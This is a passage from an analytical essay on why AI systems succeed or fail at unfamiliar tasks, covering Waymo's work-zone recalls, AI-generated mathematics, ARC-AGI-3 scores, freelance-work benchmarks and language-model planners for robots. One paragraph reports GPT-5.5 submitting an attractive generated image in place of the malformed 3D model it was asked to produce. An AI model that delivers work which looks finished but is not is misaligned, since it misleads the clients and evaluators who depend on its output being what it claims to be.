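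The same closure can also look very different from one night to the next. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at a ramp, in the Bay Area they drove between cones, and on Interstate 280 there was no work zone, only moving patrol cars. Software that has learned to recognise a work zone may not have learned the more general rule that people can close a lane in many ways. A fix based on past incidents covers the kinds of closure in those incidents, but as with the electrician's log of repair calls, some kinds will not have occurred yet.

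The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recall covered the fifth and sixth. Waymo may also have driven more freeway miles in the autumn. Without knowing how many closures its cars passed, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update failed or reduced a risk that then grew as the cars drove more.

Waymo called the autumn episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That is hard to accept given the repeated fixes, and there was a similar pattern with school buses. In December 2025 Waymo reported, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had already received new software. In November 2026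 NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after it.

### Closure lists and remote help

Waymo also uses methods that do not depend on the car interpreting a closure. Road agencies know about most planned work in advance, so a company can mark the closed lanes on its map and send cars another way. This is a form of environmental control, much like giving the CORNAV planner architectural drawings. The approach fails when a crew starts early, moves the cones or closes a lane outside the plan.

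Another fallback is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to the car's requests or suggests a path while the software keeps driving. On a freeway, a car that wrongly treats the lane as open would not request help. A car that did request it at 65 miles per hour would travel about 290 metres if a person took ten seconds to look at the images and reply, and would have passed the whole line of cones by then. The car has to slow down first, as the June software was meant to make it do. Waymo's filing describes the extra remote help as a response to cars that have already entered a work zone.

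| Kind of closure | What marks it | Is it on a list of planned closures? | Is there time to ask a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned ramp closure | Signs at the ramp | Usually | Yes, if the car slows at the sign |
| Planned lane closure | A line of cones | Usually, though its position may change | Only if the car slows early |
| Lane closed after a crash | Patrol cars, flares, a few cones | No | Only if the car slows early |
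| Police holding back traffic | Patrol cars moving across the lanes | No | Yes, if the car stays behind them |
| Officer directing a junction | Hand signals | No | Yes, once the car has stopped |

Remote help is affordable when calls are rare and short. Suppose each of 4,000 cars needs one minute of help every five hours. That makes 800 calls an hour, which would keep about 13 people busy at any time. If 4,000 repair robots each needed 15 minutes of help an hour, they would keep 1,000 people busy. Unlike a car on a freeway, a repair robot can usually stop and wait for an answer. But a remote helper can't loosen a seized screw unless the robot is physically able to do it.

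When other measures fail, Waymo restricts where and when its cars drive. It kept them off freeways in May and again in November. As an interim response to the flood problem, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. A taxi company can leave out freeways and still serve a city. A home-repair company could also turn down difficult houses, but it would have few customers if it refused every house with something unusual in it.

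### Entries without a rate

Waymo reported 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn, with no collisions or injuries. Neither count gives a failure rate, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed safely. At half a million trips a week, the fleet would have made about 2.9 million trips in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If one trip in a hundred encountered a freeway closure, the cars entered about one closure in 2,600, or about one in 260 if only one trip in a thousand did.

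The entries were also clustered, with all 13 spring entries falling on three days. The cars run much the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next, whereas other drivers need not repeat the mistake of a tired driver who misses a sign. The spring record may therefore reflect only a handful of confusing closures.

Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If a car passes n closures without entering any, and the passes are independent, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without a failure. Those passes would have to cover many different closures, because repeatedly passing the same few would give little evidence of how the cars handle a new one.

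By the same formula, 24 entries without a collision would be consistent with a collision in as many as one entry in eight, even if the entries were independent.

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than this one fault suggests. Over its driverless miles, the company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers. But crash statistics don't count cars that enter a work zone without a collision. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of those miles were probably on city streets.

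A fair test of this error would compare Waymo's cars with human drivers passing the same closures. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and crashes in American work zones kill several hundred people a year. But nobody counts the drivers who enter a closed lane and leave it without hitting anything, while Waymo has a record of where each of its cars went. The 24 entries could be more or fewer than human drivers would have made.

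## Software agents on one-off problems

A robot in a strange house has to handle an unfamiliar job and do it with hands and tools. AI agents that work only on a computer also face unfamiliar jobs, but without the physical work. In 2026 they did extremely well on some problems without a precedent and poorly on others, so novelty alone does not always defeat AI systems.

### Nine per cent of four thousand problems

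An open problem in mathematics is strictly one-off, because nobody has solved it and its solution cannot be in any training data. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 results that solve an open problem or make substantial progress on one. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

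This is a major success for mathematics, because the 372 results are new knowledge and the other 3,600 or so problems are as open as they were before. A repair robot with the same success rate would leave 91 of every 100 customers with a hole in the wall and no working socket. Mathematicians can also be pleased with any 372 solutions out of 4,000, whereas a householder needs one particular fault repaired.

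Attempts are also cheap. In August, an earlier OpenAI model found solutions to ten open problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI's estimate for the October results was about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use each.

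Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, a the cost of making it, k the cost of checking it, and d the cost of putting things right after a failure. If someone keeps trying until an attempt works, and the attempts are independent, each success costs on average

(a + k + (1 − p)d) / p.

If each attempt has a success rate p of 9.3% and a cost a of $200, and if checking is free and failures do no damage, a mathematical result costs about $2,150. Most of that is spent on failures, but the total is still very little for a theorem. Now suppose a repair robot with the same p costs $200 a visit, an inspection costs $50, and each failure ruins $500 worth of cable and plaster. One working circuit would cost about $7,600, compared with $290 at a 95% success rate.

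### Finding the good answers among the bad

A 9% success rate is useful only if somebody can tell which 9% succeeded. In the worst case, every failed attempt ends in a wrong proof that looks right. If a check passes all correct answers and catches a share s of the wrong ones, the proportion of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

| Share of wrong answers caught | Accepted answers that are correct, if 9.3% of attempts succeed | The same, if 99% of attempts succeed |
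|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 99% |
| 90% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.999% |

A system that usually fails therefore needs a nearly perfect check, and mathematics has one. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they can do that without following the whole proof. OpenAI's model wrote a Lean proof for each of the ten August results. Some of the October manuscripts came without a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that these might contain errors.

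Without an automatic checker, it takes longer to separate correct mathematics from incorrect. OpenAI tried a model on ten research-level problems in February, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. An electrician's work always has this problem, because a poor joint can pass every electrical test.

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have an even better check. A game is sold as machine code, which a processor can run but people can hardly read. The hobbyists write readable code that does the same thing. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that AI was now doing work that used to take volunteer teams years. Each game is different, and its original code is usually secret. But an agent can compile its version of one short function with the compiler that the developers used, and compare the output with the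 original game byte by byte. A mismatch appears within seconds and shows which function is wrong.

This keeps errors from accumulating, however long the game is. An agent can retry a function any number of times while the rest of the program stays the same, so it can correct nearly every error, which makes long chains of steps reliable.

### Games that come without rules

Mathematical problems and game binaries are also fully described at the start, unlike a house. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides no such description. An agent receives a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. It has to experiment to discover what the squares represent and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it needs on each level with the number people needed on their first encounter, so an agent cannot earn full marks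 by trying everything.

Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026), but scores soon rose. The latest figures below are from the 4 December results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Date of result | Standard set-up | With the developer's own memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
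| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while the developer's system also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The model's parameters are the same in both, so up to half of the score depends on whether the agent still has what it worked out ten moves earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found the same with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some failures that look like poor generalisation therefore happen because the agent has lost its earlier reasoning.

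ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the best agents learn a game. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. In a version of the test that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added one module for combat and another for moving patrols, and compared their predictions with what happened on the screen. With its memory intact, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

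Other teams have built this method into the software around the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test it against the record of past moves, and use it to plan their moves. Their system reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. It also used a form of retry that a contractor drilling a hole doesn't have, because Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and the higher score counted.

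The result is strong evidence that an AI system can efficiently work out an unfamiliar situation for itself. But the games are far more orderly than a house. ARC Prize points out that their mechanics are deterministic and closed-ended. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, everything that matters eventually appears on the grid, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level.

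### Freelance projects and plant records

Paid work for clients varies in a less orderly way. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 completed freelance projects, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

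*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the rate is probably higher now.

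Fable 5's 15.8% rate of acceptable work is well above the 9% that was considered a triumph in mathematics, but few clients would rely on it. The freelance projects are worth $633 on average, so each attempt is worth about $100 if the successes are spread evenly. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. A client would also have to inspect every result to find the good ones.

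Checking finished work is hard to automate. To save on human evaluators, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened both sets of files and decided which work a client would accept. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. Even if the judge passed every project that people did, people had rejected about two-thirds of the work it accepted. It still ranked the models almost correctly. Similarly, simulators often rank robots well but predict their success rates badly.

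One of the projects is close to building work. From a scanned plan of a property, photographs and measurements, the agent had to draw a dimensioned floor plan, suggest furniture layouts and produce realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. Newer models drew more accurate plans, but evaluators would not have accepted even Fable 5's. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, just as an electrician has to open a junction box to find a badly stripped wire. In earlier tests, agents drew houses whose design changed from one view to the next.

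The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project took people, so length does not explain their failures. If small errors had compounded at each step, as in the simple formula for long chains, the rate should have fallen. The Center for AI Safety attributes the result to differences in the kind of work, noting that models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but cannot transcribe music that a skilled person transcribes quickly.

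Agents do better when the task comes with an exact standard. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* contains 122 professional tasks, from laying out a circuit board to modelling a building's energy use, and a program grades each answer against a hidden reference. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9% of tasks fully completed, and it scored 77.4% with credit for partial success. The value of partial success depends on the task, since a partly correct financial model may still save someone time but a partly wired circuit can't be used.

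Snorkel AI also runs a test on manufacturing decisions that is closer to a site manager's work, with evidence scattered across plant-floor records, engineering documents and supplier material. Muse Wonder has the highest pass rate, at 27.8%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 19.6%. The gap in pass rates between this test and the Last Exam may come from the scattered evidence, or the tasks may be harder. Pass rates on different benchmarks are also not directly comparable.

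Even in these tests, somebody has already decided what needs doing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that such tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over the occupation. How detailed the brief is may also matter a great deal. In autumn 2025, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, while in OpenAI's GDPval test, which supplies detailed task descriptions, evaluators preferred the best model's work to a professional's in 47% of cases. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes part of the contrast to the vaguer descriptions that freelancers get from real clients. The two tests also use different standards of success and ask for different products, with GDPval's consisting largely of documents and spreadsheets.

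### Language models as planners for robots

A language model can also work on a physical job without moving anything itself. It decides what to do next, and a vision-language-action model or an ordinary control program carries out each step. If the plan is right with probability P, and a right plan is carried out successfully with probability E, the robot succeeds with probability

S = P × E.

A low S does not show which factor caused it. To find out, researchers can make one of the two parts nearly perfect and measure the loss that the other still causes.

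Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in October 2025, does this by making the movements trivial. Language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and had to help deliver butter, for example by finding the right package, noticing that the person who asked for it had moved, and waiting until that person had taken it. The robot needed no hands, and the models could call ready-made commands for driving. The best model averaged 40%. People who controlled the same robot remotely averaged 95%, so E was at least about 0.95 and the model's P was about 0.42. Planning accounted for nearly all the failures, and the models did worst at planning routes with several legs and at understanding what people wanted.

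Those models are older than the ones that mastered ARC-AGI-3, and scores on unfamiliar tasks have gone out of date within months. The robot can also inspect office furniture more easily than the inside of a wall, because it can drive over and look.

Google DeepMind trained a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, specifically for this role. In the company's Gemini Robotics 1.5 system, from September 2025, the model breaks a request into steps, looks up information such as local recycling rules, and passes one instruction at a time to a vision-language-action model. In the company's tests, it made fewer planning errors than a general-purpose Gemini model directing the same arms. In Butter-Bench, however, models with this kind of training did no better than general ones. The training may help a planner choose steps that a particular pair of arms can carry out, which matters little when the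 robot only drives.

In Hickok's tests on tasks that need hands, the robot model Galaxea 0.5 succeeded in 53% of real trials on its own and in 64% when GPT-6.1 Sol handled everything except the grasping. Some of Galaxea's failures were therefore errors of judgement that a better planner could avoid. The combined system had succeeded in 84% of the same tasks in simulation. The language model was the same in both settings, so most of the 20-point drop probably came from the physical side.

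When a trained planner replaced the human coach for Physical Intelligence's robots on five kitchen tasks, success hardly changed, so the planner's P was about as good as a person's on tasks of that kind. Better language models will keep raising P but can do little about E, which for a stripped screw or a crumbling wire depends on the gripper and on how the material behaves.

### What the easy cases have in common

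| Work | Is the problem fully described at the start? | What does a failed attempt cost? | How does anyone know it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Yes | Computing time | Proof checker, or weeks of expert reading |
| Rebuilding a game's code | Yes, in the finished program | Computing time | Comparison with the original, in seconds |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No, but experiments reveal it | A few extra moves | The game responds at once |
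| Freelance projects | Partly | Computing time and the client's patience | A person opens and inspects the files |
| Repair in an old house | No, and finding out means opening things up | Materials, damage, hours on site | Tests find some faults, and others appear years later |

All five kinds of work are one-off, so that cannot explain why agents succeed at some and fail at others. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that an agent can do without a full description if it can experiment easily and see the effect of each move. Freelance projects suggest that easy, harmless retries are not enough. An agent can redo an animation any number of times without damaging anything, but it needs to know what is wrong with the last version. The Center for AI Safety found that adding a second agent as a demanding critic improved the results, which fits this explanation, although the critics were no better than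 the automated judge at operating professional software.

The effect of reversibility is hard to isolate because nearly every action in these tests can be undone. Software agents lose this advantage once their actions affect anything outside the computer's own workspace. An agent that deletes a customer's only copy of a database, or sends an email to the wrong person, can't undo the mistake, just as a robot can't restore a cable it has cut too short.

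Some physical work can also have quick checks and easy retries. A lever connector with a clear housing provides both, which a screw terminal doesn't, because an electrician can see whether the copper is fully in and reopen the joint if it isn't. A technician who uses a chatbot to suggest causes for a fault can likewise discard a bad suggestion before touching anything. But neither tool helps with any drilling that has to be done first.

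### The rival explanation from training data

Mathematics and programming also have far more training data than any kind of repair. A language model has trained on most published mathematics and an enormous amount of public code, but people have recorded very little of what electricians do with their hands. On this view, the October model succeeded because each new theorem needed techniques that were already in the literature, and a robot fails in an old house because its training data lacks the techniques it needs. Retries and checks would then be helpful but not essential.

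The two explanations are partly the same, because quick checks also produce training data. When a program can check every attempt, the model can train by trial and reward with no human labels, and each attempt becomes another example. Lean's main library has about two million lines, which is tiny compared with the public code in Python, yet AI models now write long Lean proofs. Simulation does the same for robots, but it stops helping where the simulator misjudges attempts.

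Success on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to explain by training data alone, because the test games are secret. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 using a single graphics card. It tested guesses about each game's rules with short bursts of moves and saved confirmed and rejected rules to files. No part of the model was trained on the test games. But Frieder had trained some of its weights by reinforcement learning on records of earlier agent runs, and the underlying model had already learned from a vast amount of code. Both kinds of training gave it plenty of data on how to investigate a problem.

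Agents' failures at freelance work are also hard to account for with the data explanation. The web is full of finished logos, building designs and animations, but agents still fail at most such projects. A supporter of the explanation can answer that the web holds the products but seldom the thousands of clicks that made them.

To separate the two, a laboratory could give one model the same few hundred open problems twice, once with a proof checker and unlimited attempts, and once with a single attempt and no checker. The training data would be identical, so any drop in the success rate would come from losing the retries and checks. The nearest existing result is from RoboARC, where full knowledge and retries doubled the coding agent's success on simulated puzzles. Much of the gain came from knowing exact shapes and positions. So information can matter a great deal even when the training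 data stays the same.

The reverse experiment would keep the checks and reduce the data. Programming languages make this possible because some have far more public code than others, while compilers and tests work equally well for all of them. If agents with unlimited retries did as well in an obscure language as in Python, data would matter less than it seems, but if they still did worse, the checks could not make up for missing data.

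To test a robot, a workshop could build twenty copies of one section of old wall, with a kind of wiring missing from the robot's training data, and let the robot try each copy once with no further training. If its attempts succeeded 9% of the time and were independent, it would have an 85% chance of at least one success in the twenty. A robot that learned from its failures would do better than that. If the robot failed on nearly every wall tested this way, even after twenty tries, it would lack a skill that retries cannot supply. The engineers could then give it demonstrations from other old houses, allow it a single attempt on a new wall, and see how much of the missing skill the demonstrations had supplied.
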